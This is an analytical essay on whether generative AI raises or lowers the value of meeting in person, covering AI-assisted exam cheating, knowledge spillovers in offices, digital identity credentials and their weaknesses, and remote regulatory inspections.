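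Concealed devices are a bigger problem for the return to exam halls. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung Min-ho, 2026) reports that the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted in November 2026 to cheating in a supervised hall. He photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone. He got 159 of 160 questions right in the first stage. Four proctors who supervised him noticed nothing suspicious. He also admitted to using the same method in the first stage of the certified public accountant exam.

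People who cheated in exams with hidden cameras used to need an accomplice outside who knew the subject and could answer quickly. A language model can now do that at almost no cost, so they can cheat without involving anyone who might report them. The test-taker in the Korean case was caught because he posted his near-perfect scores online and other people found them implausible. Someone who deliberately missed 20 questions might have escaped notice.

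Proctors in Korea have caught some test takers with smart glasses. *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports two cases in English tests in May, the first detected in the country. *Lawmaker seeks $4.9 mil. budget to detect AI smart glasses cheating* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) reports six cases in national licensing exams by the end of October. These figures exclude anyone the proctors missed. Korean universities have also been rewriting their exam-room rules, according to *As AI glasses get harder to detect* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026).

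The day after the tax accountant's confession, the government said it would inspect every pair of glasses in every session of the national college entrance exam. Anyone caught with a smart device would lose that year's results and be barred from the next year's exam (Reuters, *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates*, 2026). The ministry planned to put one person in charge of spotting smart glasses at each of 1,312 sites, but no site would have a radio-signal detector this year (Jung Min-ho, *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating*, 2026). Inspecting glasses would not have exposed the tax accountant, who didn't use any.

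Concealed devices reduce the advantage of a test centre. Suppose a remote exam catches 20% of people who cheat with AI and a supervised hall catches 90%, a gap of 70 percentage points. If hidden cameras cut the hall's rate to 60%, the gap shrinks to 40 points. The share of candidates who would have to cheat to justify the hall's extra cost then rises by 75%, for example from 2% to 3.5%. Radio detectors and bag searches could recover some of the lost detection, but they make the hall more expensive. The lawmaker's proposal for detection equipment and extra staff in licensing exams would cost 6.57 billion won ($4.9 million).

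## Does generative AI change the value of working near other people?

Most people who go to an office go for help, ideas and company rather than to confirm that their colleagues are real. Firms pay high city rents partly so that staff can learn from people nearby. Economists use the term knowledge spillover for useful knowledge that passes between firms or workers without anyone selling it. AI could make spillovers more or less valuable even if nobody used it for fraud.

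### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone locations to measure how knowledge spreads between firms. From September 2016 to November 2017, they followed the phones of about 51,500 people who worked at the Silicon Valley offices of firms that file patents. They counted a "meeting" whenever two people from different buildings spent at least ten minutes in the same square of about 150 metres during the same half-hour. Then they checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often.

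A correlation between meetings and citations would prove little, because an engineer who finds another firm's patent useful may arrange to meet its inventor. Atkin and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that changes how often people meet but should affect citations only through those meetings. Suppose firms A and B both file patents. A is next door to a medical-device maker, and B is next door to a caterer. The device maker and the caterer belong to industries that neither cite nor supply each other, so if their staff often cross paths, it is probably because they use the same restaurants, stations and schools. Staff at A and B will then cross paths too, whether or not their firms have anything to discuss.

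Atkin and colleagues ignored the neighbours' encounters within 5 km of A or B, in case a firm had chosen its address to be near another. They also controlled for the distance between firms and differences in their workers' income and education.

Removing a quarter of the meetings would cut citations between Silicon Valley firms by an estimated 8%. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home permanently, meetings would fall by an estimated 17% and citations by 5%. Each person who stays at home also makes the office less useful to others. In a given half-hour, someone at the office had a 21% chance of crossing paths with another office worker, compared with 3% for two people working from home.

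Two phones being in the same block doesn't prove that their owners spoke. Firms that meet may also cite each other instead of other firms they would have cited, in which case the 8% figure would overstate the loss of total knowledge. Atkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that Silicon Valley has an unusual culture of discussing work after hours. Even so, the comparison between neighbouring firms makes the study much better evidence than a correlation between distance and citations.

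The benefit seems to come mostly from chance encounters. When Atkin and colleagues used only the neighbours' encounters on evenings and weekends, when people plan few business meetings, they got an estimate similar to the one from working hours. They think the typical case is someone running into an old classmate or former colleague in a coffee queue.

Chance meetings are hard to include in the premium on physical presence, because nobody can choose to hold one by video instead. Firms pay for them through rent. If a central office costs $2,000 more per worker each year than a suburban one, a firm with 100 workers pays an extra $200,000 a year for everything the location provides, including chance meetings.

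### What the pandemic did to novel patents

The pandemic stopped many of these encounters at once. *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* (Gaetani, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied American patent applications from 2011 to 2021. It measured a patent's novelty by counting the pairs of words in it that had never appeared together in an earlier patent. For each town or district, it calculated the scores that only the top 1% and the top 5% of patents exceeded.

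Before the pandemic, a place with twice the population density of another scored about 154 word pairs higher on the top-1% measure. In 2020 and 2021 that advantage shrank by 18.5%, to about 125, and the advantage on the top-5% measure shrank by 22.9%. Dense places kept their advantage in the number of patents, and the novelty of the typical patent didn't change with density. Online contact seems to have been good enough for most inventions.

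Phone data showed that people in dense places cut back most on going to work and to restaurants. When Gaetani and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated loss of novelty shrank by a third to two-thirds. Teams whose members lived near each other lost no more novelty than scattered teams, which suggests that inventors missed out on contact with people outside their own team.

These percentages are changes in the absolute gap between dense and sparse places. In relative terms, dense places did not lose significantly more novelty than sparse ones, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the same percentage loss is a larger absolute loss where scores start higher. Gaetani and colleagues prefer the absolute measure because they expected the pandemic to affect only exceptional inventions.

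They call the setback temporary, but their data end in 2021, so the recovery is a forecast. Later patent data will be harder to interpret because ChatGPT was released in November 2022, just as people were returning to offices.

### Two predictions about AI

Language models can supply codified knowledge, the kind people can write down, to anyone with an internet connection. A junior lawyer in a small town can get a decent first draft of a contract as easily as one in London. One prediction is that tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, then becomes the scarce kind. The lawyer in London can still learn it by watching a senior partner handle a difficult client, and that advantage may be worth more once everyone has the same drafts.

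The opposite prediction is that people will ask a model what they used to ask the person at the next desk. Goff, who reviews research on how societies change as they grow, argues that AI differs from earlier communication technology because people can get knowledge from it "without another person at the other end". A phone call connects two people who may later want to meet, as in Gaspar and Glaeser's model, but asking a chatbot a question does not.

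Output per head tends to rise with a city's population raised to a small power, usually between 0.05 and 0.10. Goff makes the testable forecast that this exponent will fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. If it fell from 0.07 to 0.06, doubling a city's population would be associated with 4.2% more output per head instead of 5.0%. Such a small change would be hard to detect because the exponent depends heavily on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. Goff also admits that it could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

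Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI will codify local knowledge that used to be tacit. Goff cites an early field study of this by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in which about 5,000 customer-support agents received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, but hardly at all for experienced agents. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of experienced agents, which novices might otherwise have learned by sitting near them.

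This weakens the first prediction, at least for work that leaves a record. A support centre stores thousands of conversations that a model can learn from. Most of what a partner does to calm a client over lunch goes unrecorded, though software that records and summarizes meetings could change that.

### Asking a model instead of a colleague

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Staff had begun turning to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported fewer chances to collaborate or mentor. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Anthropic's later *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes this as normal practice and advises asking Claude to explain a piece of code instead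 of looking for whoever wrote it.

These Anthropic employees are early adopters, so other workplaces may change more slowly. They are also reporting on their own employer's product, but Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate a loss of mentoring.

Other comments from Anthropic's staff suggest that AI can make time together more productive. One engineer said that a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could become a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues there to give feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, found that working mostly with AI agents could become lonely, and started holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches. One of the team's leaders said she learned something every time she watched someone work, which is how tacit knowledge is thought to spread.

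Generative AI could raise or lower the total value of sitting near colleagues, depending on which questions it answers and whether it leads people to ask harder ones. Suppose an engineer asks colleagues 20 questions a week. Compared with asking by video, being in the same office is worth $5 for each of 18 routine questions and $60 for each of two hard ones, or $210 in total. If AI answers all the routine questions, the total falls to $120, even though the average value per question rises from $10.50 to $60. But AI may also let the engineer take on more ambitious projects. If these produce four hard questions a week instead of two, the total rises to $240, which is more than the original $210.

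People may not limit AI to routine questions, though. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked 248 knowledge workers how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help with various tasks, which they imagined doing with or without AI. Having AI in the scenario lowered their stated intention to ask, most of all for brainstorming. If people behave this way in practice, AI could reduce the loose exchange of ideas that seems to matter for the most novel patents.

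The experiment measured intentions in imaginary situations, and colleagues can help by chat as well as in person. Workers were more willing to ask for help when colleagues could see their AI use in a shared workspace, so the effect may depend partly on how a firm sets up its tools. Chow and colleagues cite other research in which frequent AI users felt lonelier and wanted company more, and helped their colleagues more as a result.

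Experiments on whole teams can be misleading about the value of working near other people. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) put 435 people into 122 teams and gave each team no ChatGPT, one shared account, or an account for each member. It concluded that AI improves teamwork and makes traditional teams less necessary. A smaller team may have fewer meetings, but its remaining members could still gain as much from sitting together. To test how AI changes the value of working near other people, researchers would have to vary both access to AI and whether the team shares a room.

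### What the Beijing study measured

Supporters of the first prediction can point to Beijing, where the jobs most exposed to AI have stayed in the centre. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models judge how much of the work in each of 1,605 occupations AI could affect, then averaged these estimates across the jobs advertised in each neighbourhood.

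The jobs most exposed to generative AI were concentrated in the Zhongguancun technology district, the Financial Street and the central business district. This concentration did not weaken after ChatGPT's release and may have increased, although exposed jobs also spread to a newer centre on the city's edge. He et al. conclude that valuable creative work still relies on tacit knowledge exchanged face to face, and that AI increases the benefits of firms and workers clustering together.

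That conclusion goes well beyond the data, which include nothing on meetings or on whether anybody used AI. The exposure map shows where employers advertise for programmers, analysts and similar staff. These jobs might stay in central Beijing because people learn from each other there, but long leases, good transport or a prestigious address might also keep them there, and two years is a short time for companies to move.

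The wage results don't clearly support the conclusion either. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages in neighbourhoods whose 2018 exposure was one standard deviation higher fell by about 13% relative to others. The estimated gap was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. If AI had made working in these neighbourhoods more productive, one might expect pay there to rise. Landlords could have taken the gain instead, but the study has no data on rents.

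He and colleagues instead think pay fell because AI made skilled tasks easier for less skilled people while graduates kept crowding into the same jobs. Their data from 2018 to 2024 fit both explanations. The link between AI exposure and pay turned from positive to negative as jobs required more education or attracted more competition, and both patterns were highly significant. But when they tested whether pay fell further after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods with higher education requirements or stronger competition, neither result was statistically significant. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT, when the government was tightening its regulation of technology companies. The estimates account for that and still show a fall, so AI is a plausible cause of lower pay, but the study provides little evidence about the value of meeting in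 person.

Research on other cities doesn't settle this question. Kikuchi's *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (2025) reports that AI increased the concentration of work in Tokyo by 4 to 5 percentage points, but its data run from 2000 to 2023, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI.

Goff proposes a better test using wages. Young workers usually gain the most from being in a large city, possibly because they have the most to learn. If AI replaces nearby colleagues as a source of knowledge, that gain should shrink most in the industries AI affects most. Goff knew of nobody who had tried this test. The result would need to be interpreted carefully, because AI could also lower young workers' pay by reducing demand for juniors everywhere. He and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found a 14% drop in hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

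It would also matter whether young people learn from the city at large or from their own firm. Wages grow faster in large French cities, but *There's Nothing in the Air* (Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman, 2025) found that 80% of the difference disappeared after accounting for workers' firms and coworkers. This counts against the idea that people learn much from the city at large, but they may still learn from colleagues, because the calculation also removes the effect of having good coworkers. If most learning happens inside the firm, staff who ask Claude instead of each other are replacing the part of city life that matters most for their careers.

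### When work on a screen becomes cheap

AI could also raise the relative price of in-person services without changing the services themselves. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports a day, a barber gives ten haircuts a day, and both earn the same, so a haircut costs as much as a report. AI then lets the analyst write 50 reports a day. If barbers still earn as much as analysts, because they would otherwise retrain as analysts, haircuts are now scarcer relative to reports, and each costs as much as five reports.

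This depends on analysts having enough work. If customers want only a few more reports, firms will need fewer analysts, and some may become barbers and push down barbers' pay.

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) presents a model in which cheaper AI raises wages for work that draws on first-hand human experience, which Wong argues is missing from AI training data. But people can often share such experience by video, so a higher wage for it doesn't necessarily mean a higher premium on physical presence.

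Relative scarcity can reduce the number of in-person exchanges because it raises the cost of being there. Suppose a tutor charges $60 for an hour online and $90 for an hour at the pupil's home, to cover half an hour of travel. If tutors' pay doubles, the prices become $120 and $180, and the extra cost of a home visit rises from $30 to $60. A family willing to pay a premium of up to $40 for home visits would switch to online lessons, unless its own income had risen enough to lift that premium above $60.

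### The human touch

In February 2026 Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argued in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that many jobs have survived decades of automation because people like dealing with people. The player piano dates from 1895, yet bars still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had ordering tablets since 2013 but still employ 1.9 million waiters. Expensive restaurants have more staff per table, which suggests that people buy more human service as they get richer. If AI makes people richer, demand for such work should grow.

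The totals are less impressive when compared with population growth. A reader pointed out that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown more than four and a half times, so there are a little over half as many musicians per head. The waiter example is also weaker than it seems, because tablets automated only part of the job. They can take orders and payments but can't carry plates. The number of people in a job also doesn't show what customers would pay to keep it human, since some of these jobs may survive because their wages are low.

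Ozimek concedes that recorded sound put cinema musicians out of work, that most furniture now comes from factories, and that AI could push some workers' pay so low that they would rather not work. He proposes a wage subsidy in case that happens.

The main difficulty for the premium on presence is that many of his examples need a human but not one in the room. The owner of a supposed Picasso was upset to learn that it was a forgery, but had never expected to meet the artist. People watch human film actors on a screen, and insurance agents and travel agents can do most of their work by telephone. Live music and fine dining are better examples, because video is a poor substitute for being there. But the premium there was already high before AI, and the argument needs evidence that it has risen.

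### What wages, rents and job advertisements could show

The three accounts make different predictions about prices that researchers can observe.

| Measure | Tacit knowledge becomes scarcer | AI replaces colleagues | In-person services become relatively scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for young workers in large cities, in jobs exposed to AI | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Rents for central offices compared with suburban ones | Rise | Fall | Little change |
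| Share of advertisements for exposed jobs that require regular office attendance | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Pay of carers and waiters compared with office workers | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The Beijing data offer partial evidence on the last row. Advertised pay held fairly steady in the least exposed neighbourhoods and fell in the most exposed ones, so relative pay moved in the direction that relative scarcity predicts. But the least exposed areas have factories as well as shops and restaurants, and factory workers don't sell face-to-face contact. The gap also narrowed because office pay fell, without a rise in pay for in-person work. A better comparison would follow jobs that are equally hard to automate but differ in whether the worker has to be there, such as home care and telephone counselling.

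Rents and attendance rules can also be misleading measures of the value of working near other people. A firm may give up central offices because AI lets it employ fewer people, even if each remaining worker gains more from being there, so rent per worker would be more useful than total rent. An employer may also call staff in to guard against impostors. A rule requiring new recruits to visit once probably reflects that worry, whereas one requiring three days a week near an experienced colleague suggests the employer still expects people to learn from each other.

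## Can digital credentials replace a visit?

Digital credentials are meant to let someone prove their identity at one office and reuse that proof with every employer, bank and supplier they deal with later. When a bank checks a passport over a video call, somebody has to judge whether the document and the face are real, and a good deepfake could fool them. Software checks a credential's digital signature mathematically, so better deepfakes don't affect the result.

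### How a signed credential works

*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) distinguishes the owner of a digital identity, the issuer who vouches for it, and the verifier who relies on it. If Maria applies for a job abroad, for example, she is the owner, the passport office is the issuer, and the employer is the verifier.

1. Maria's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see.
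2. The passport office checks who she is, puts her name and public key in a digital record, and signs the record with its own private key.
3. The employer sends her phone a random number.
4. Her phone signs the number with her private key and returns it with the record.
5. The employer's software uses the passport office's public key to check the record, and Maria's public key to check her signature on the random number.

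Someone who copies the record can't sign the random number without Maria's private key. A recording of her last reply won't work either, because the number changes each time. The employer also checks the issuer's list of cancelled credentials, in case she has reported her phone stolen. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) contrasts these checks with paper documents, whose security depends on scarce materials and the difficulty of forgery.

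The employer still has to trust that the passport office enrolled the right person and that Maria is the one holding the phone.

### What different credentials prove

| Credential | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, which replaces a password | Whoever is signing in holds the key enrolled for this account | Who enrolled in the first place |
| Government wallet, which holds official identity data on a phone | A state issued this identity to the holder of this key | Whether the right person is using the phone |
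| Signed media record, which a camera attaches to a photo or video | The file hasn't changed since the camera signed it | Whether the scene was genuine |
| Personhood credential | The issuer accepted the holder as a real person it had not enrolled before | Which person it is |

Passkeys are the most common of these credentials. A passkey works only on the website where the user created it, so a lookalike site can't trick someone into handing it over. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the industry body that promotes them, counts 5 billion in use. The alliance estimated about 3 billion the year before, according to Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025).

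Workplaces have been slower to give up passwords. In FIDO's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, 68% were using, rolling out or testing passkeys. But only 30% said their staff mainly signed in with passkeys, while 57% said they still mainly used passwords, with or without a second step. Passkeys also authenticate an account holder without verifying who that person is, so an impostor who gets a remote job and enrols a passkey on the first day can sign in with it normally.

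A government wallet can help with identity proofing too. Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web* that EU law requires every member state to offer residents at least one free wallet. Each person's set of identity data must be unique within the country. The rules also define identity data for companies, which could help a buyer confirm that a new supplier legally exists. But a trader in Lagos could not use that data to find out whether the supplier will send the shoes.

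Signed media records are useful when someone submits a photograph as evidence, such as a picture of a damaged car for an insurance claim. The smartphone app Truepic takes signed photographs. A fraudster could still photograph a fake image on a screen and get a valid signature. A missing signature proves little as long as many genuine photographs don't have one.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that show only that the holder is a person. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the holder uses a different pseudonym with each website so that nobody can connect their accounts. The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break advanced cryptography. Someone who wants 10,000 verified accounts on a site that allows one each would need credentials from 10,000 people.

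Personhood credentials do much less against a single targeted fraud. The people who defrauded Arup could each have held a genuine one while impersonating its finance chief. A signature from the finance chief's key would have been more useful, because the employee they deceived could have checked it without judging whether a face was real.

### One visit instead of many

Many credentials still depend on one physical check at the start. World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, verifies people with an iris scanner called the Orb. It photographs the eyes and face, then turns the images into a code that shows whether the person has enrolled before. World calls this a "one-time process", according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. World opened its identity app to more than 150 countries in October, but full proof of being human still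 requires visiting an Orb (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026)).

A digital credential can rely on an in-person check made years earlier. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer could accept a passport as evidence that its holder once completed the necessary steps in person. NIST's strictest level of identity proofing requires applicants to come to a site, and that proofing could also support years of remote use.

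Requiring presence only at the start reduces the number of visits but makes the remaining one more valuable. Suppose ten organizations would each ask a person to come in, at a cost of $40 a trip. Accepting an impostor would cost each organization $10,000, and the share of impostors caught is 80 percentage points higher with a visit than with a remote check. For any one organization, the visit is worth its cost if more than 0.5% of applicants are impostors.

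If one visit serves all ten organizations, the person makes nine fewer trips. But an impostor who gets through can then defraud them of $100,000 in total, so the visit is worthwhile even if only 0.05% of applicants are impostors. The issuer should therefore check people more carefully than any one of the organizations would have on its own.

Requiring even one visit can put people off. World planned to verify a billion people but had reached nearly 18 million by April, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). The article suggests that the need to visit in person and reluctance to hand over biometric data may both have slowed it down. World had announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, so it has grown, but only about one person in 450 worldwide has been to an Orb, and an employer that required this credential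 would exclude almost everyone.

World is trying to give people more reasons to enrol. It raised $52 million in July to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). It has since launched tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

### When a credential beats a visit

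A credential adds a third option to the earlier decision rule, which compared a visit with an ordinary remote exchange. Suppose hiring a fake candidate would cost an employer $100,000 and 1% of finalists are fake. A visit costs $600 extra and catches 90% of them, while a credential check costs $20 and catches 70%. For simplicity, assume that an ordinary video call catches none and that meeting in person has no other benefits.

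| Option | Expected loss prevented | Extra cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video call | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Video call with a credential | $700 | $20 | $680 |
| Visit | $900 | $600 | $300 |

The visit would be worth making if the only alternative were an ordinary call. But it prevents only $200 more in losses than the credential and costs $580 more, so the employer should use the credential. The premium on physical presence has fallen from $900 to $200 because the best remote option has improved.

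With d<sub>C</sub> for the credential's detection rate, c<sub>F</sub> for the cost of the visit and c<sub>C</sub> for the cost of the credential, the rule is to meet in person if

**(1−q)(vF−vR) + qL(dF−d<sub>C</sub>) > c<sub>F</sub> − c<sub>C</sub>**

In this example, the visit is a better choice than the credential if more than 2.9% of finalists are false. At the original rate of 1%, it is better only if meeting a genuine finalist brings at least $384 in ordinary benefits, such as a better sense of whether they would work well with the team.

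These detection rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a credential caught only 30% of false finalists, a visit would prevent $600 more in losses and would barely be worth the extra $580.

### Why credentials don't catch AI-assisted performance

A candidate can present a genuine credential and then read out answers from a language model. The signature shows whose key the candidate holds, but not whether the answers are the candidate's own. The Maryland man who got remote jobs for people overseas would probably have passed a digital wallet check too.

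Some credentials explicitly allow AI to act for the holder. In March, World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act for verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Porcelli's proposed web of verified people would also let someone's software browse pages for them, and a machine could have written those pages.

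The employer's choice therefore depends partly on the mix of false finalists. Suppose the credential catches 70% of impostors but no AI-assisted candidates, while a visit with an unaided test catches 90% of both. The credential is still the better choice if every false finalist is an impostor, but the visit is better if more than about 54% of them are who they say they are but relied on AI. The surveys of job candidates suggest that AI-assisted performance is more common than impersonation, although hiring a weak employee usually does less damage than hiring a thief.

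An examining body could narrow the gap with a different credential, a signed record of a result earned in a supervised hall, which employers could check from anywhere. The candidate would prove their ability in person once instead of at every interview. But the record would be only as reliable as the exam, and the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam could have obtained a valid one by cheating.

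### Lost phones and dishonest issuers

Someone who steals a phone usually needs its passcode or the owner's face or fingerprint to use the keys stored on it. It may be easier to pretend to be an owner who has lost their phone. If a help desk restores access because a caller sounds like the owner, an attacker with a cloned voice can get around the credential without breaking its cryptography.

In FIDO's survey, 89% of organizations were confident they could restore access for an employee who had lost a passkey, although only 38% were very confident. Of the confident organizations, 40% relied partly on a manager or colleague to vouch for the employee. Vouching works well when the two meet in person, but much less well on a video call. The survey measured confidence, not how often fraudsters get through, so it can't show that recovery is safe.

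Many passkeys also synchronize between a user's devices through an online account, which makes it easier to replace a lost phone but gives thieves another account to attack. Among organizations that reported technical or recovery barriers, 39% worried about people exporting synchronized passkeys. In the same group, 36% said it was complicated to enrol remote employees, a step during which an impostor could gain access.

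A bribed or careless issuer can do more damage than one stolen phone. Suppose an official sells 1,000 false credentials. Their signatures are all valid, so employers and banks can't tell the false credentials from genuine ones. If the fraud is discovered, the issuer may have to cancel everything that official signed, which would force honest holders to enrol again. If an issuer enrols people by video, someone who fools it with a deepfake can then use the credential with everyone who trusts that issuer.

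Adler and colleagues warn that issuers could create fraudulent credentials for their own use and recommend outside audits. They also prefer several competing issuers to one, so that no single body controls who counts as a person. The drawback is that each person can then hold several credentials.

### Rented identities

A credential can belong to a real, unique person and still be under someone else's control. Idena, a blockchain network that launched in 2019, tried to give each person exactly one account. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, which made it hard for one person to keep many accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that the puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022.

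Renting accounts was harder to stop than selling them. Participants earned $2 to $14 per session, and part of their earnings stayed locked in the account. Anyone who sold an account could later withdraw that money and cancel the account, so buying one was risky. Operators instead controlled the accounts themselves and paid people to keep solving the puzzles. 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts by May 2022.

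Nikulin founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure. But Idena enrolled people online and paid them for having an account. A credential without rewards might attract fewer operators.

Enrolling in person doesn't solve this problem, because people can hand over their accounts afterwards. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relayed a report that people in China were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. World, then called Worldcoin, said the main concern was people selling verified accounts. The crypto investigator ZachXBT has since accused the project of allowing a black market in these accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. These reports don't show what share of accounts were sold.

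A price of $30 per account still deters some fraud. A spammer who makes $5 from each of 10,000 accounts would spend $300,000 to earn $50,000. But someone who expects to steal $100,000 from one employer would barely notice the $30. Credentials are therefore likely to deter mass fraud more than fraud against a carefully chosen target.

Checking the holder's face again at each use would make it harder to rent out a credential. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft World designs that do this and tie the result to the credential and the request. In one design, the comparison runs on a protected cloud server that has access to the raw images. These checks would help against stolen phones, but they would make the credential depend on a camera again, and someone renting out their identity could still show their face whenever the renter asked.

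### Who gets left out, and who is watching

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If employers and banks accept only a government wallet, these people will be worse off than they were when a video call was enough.

An employer can keep a visit as the alternative to a digital credential. If 80% of finalists use the $20 credential and the other 20% visit at $600 each, the average cost is $136 per finalist. The visit should be at least as strict a check as the credential, or fraudsters will choose it. It also needs to be somewhere people can reach, and the employer should pay the fare, since people without digital documents are often poor.

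Privacy is a problem even for people who have a credential. If Maria shows the same signed record to ten websites, the sites can compare records and work out that she is the same person. Porcelli proposes that she show her official identity to one issuer, which would sign a batch of anonymous tokens without seeing them. She could then use a different token at each site, which would learn only that a person had vouched for the visitor. This might suit a discussion forum, but an employer needs to know her name.

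Many websites collect far more than that. Porcelli cites research on American states that require websites to check visitors' ages. One company serves more than 60% of the sites that check ages, and it often requires a photograph of the visitor's face and an identity document. Visiting an office also reveals someone's face and name, but it doesn't usually give one company a record of which websites they use.

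### Can AI break the signatures?

In 2024 Adler and colleagues reasonably assumed that AI could not forge advanced cryptography. That assumption now looks less secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The finding did not affect any system in production.

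In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards, including a signature standard called ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. Breaking even the weakest version would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer. The attack becomes relatively more efficient as one dimension of the system grows, but ML-DSA fixes that dimension at 256, and its stronger versions gain security in another way.

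CIRG expects the attack to improve, and it is unclear whether better versions will threaten the standards. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organizations to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, and notes that few systems have adopted it yet.

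Older signatures may be the more pressing concern. CIRG notes that a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to US officials, AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Issuers can replace a weakening signature scheme before it fails, because a forged credential is useless once verifiers stop accepting that type of signature. An encrypted message is harder to protect, since a spy can store it today and read it in ten years. CIRG also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. If verifiers required two such signatures on each credential, a forger would have to break both schemes.

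If a signature scheme failed before it was replaced, issuers could no longer use holders' signatures to tell them from forgers. Issuers with no other secure way to recognize people would probably have to ask them to enrol again in person.

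## What happens to oversight when remote evidence can be faked?

A digital signature can show which company sent a safety record, but not whether the company made it up. Oversight, here meaning checking and approving what others do, relies heavily on such records. An inspector at a desk can cover far more sites than one who travels, but this helps only if most of the records are true.

### Desk reviews and visits

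The pandemic forced the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try remote oversight on a large scale. Between March and September 2020, it carried out only three inspections abroad and 52 at home, compared with about 400 domestic inspections in earlier years, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA, GMP Inspections and COVID-19*. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in medical regulation, reports that in the 2020 fiscal year the FDA made more than 310 requests for records in place of routine inspections, and over 130 more to support decisions on new products.

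GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's remote assessments of drug manufacturers declined once inspections resumed, and that the agency planned to keep them largely for targeted use. During the pandemic, GAO had warned that the alternative tools were "not a long-term or comprehensive substitute" for inspections, according to *GAO criticizes FDA's current Inspections Approach*. RAPS reported that some files were too large to send and that some companies' security systems blocked uploads. The return to visits followed the end of the pandemic, and AI played no obvious part in it.

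Oversight of clinical trials seems to have moved in the opposite direction. GAO's *Clinical Research* found that on-site inspections had declined while the FDA made more use of remote assessments. The difference may exist because a trial consists largely of patient records, whereas a factory has machines and storerooms to look at. A shortage of inspectors could also lead an agency to rely more on remote assessments. The FDA inspected drug manufacturers 1,065 times in fiscal year 2023, 36% less often than in 2019, partly because it had fewer investigators available.

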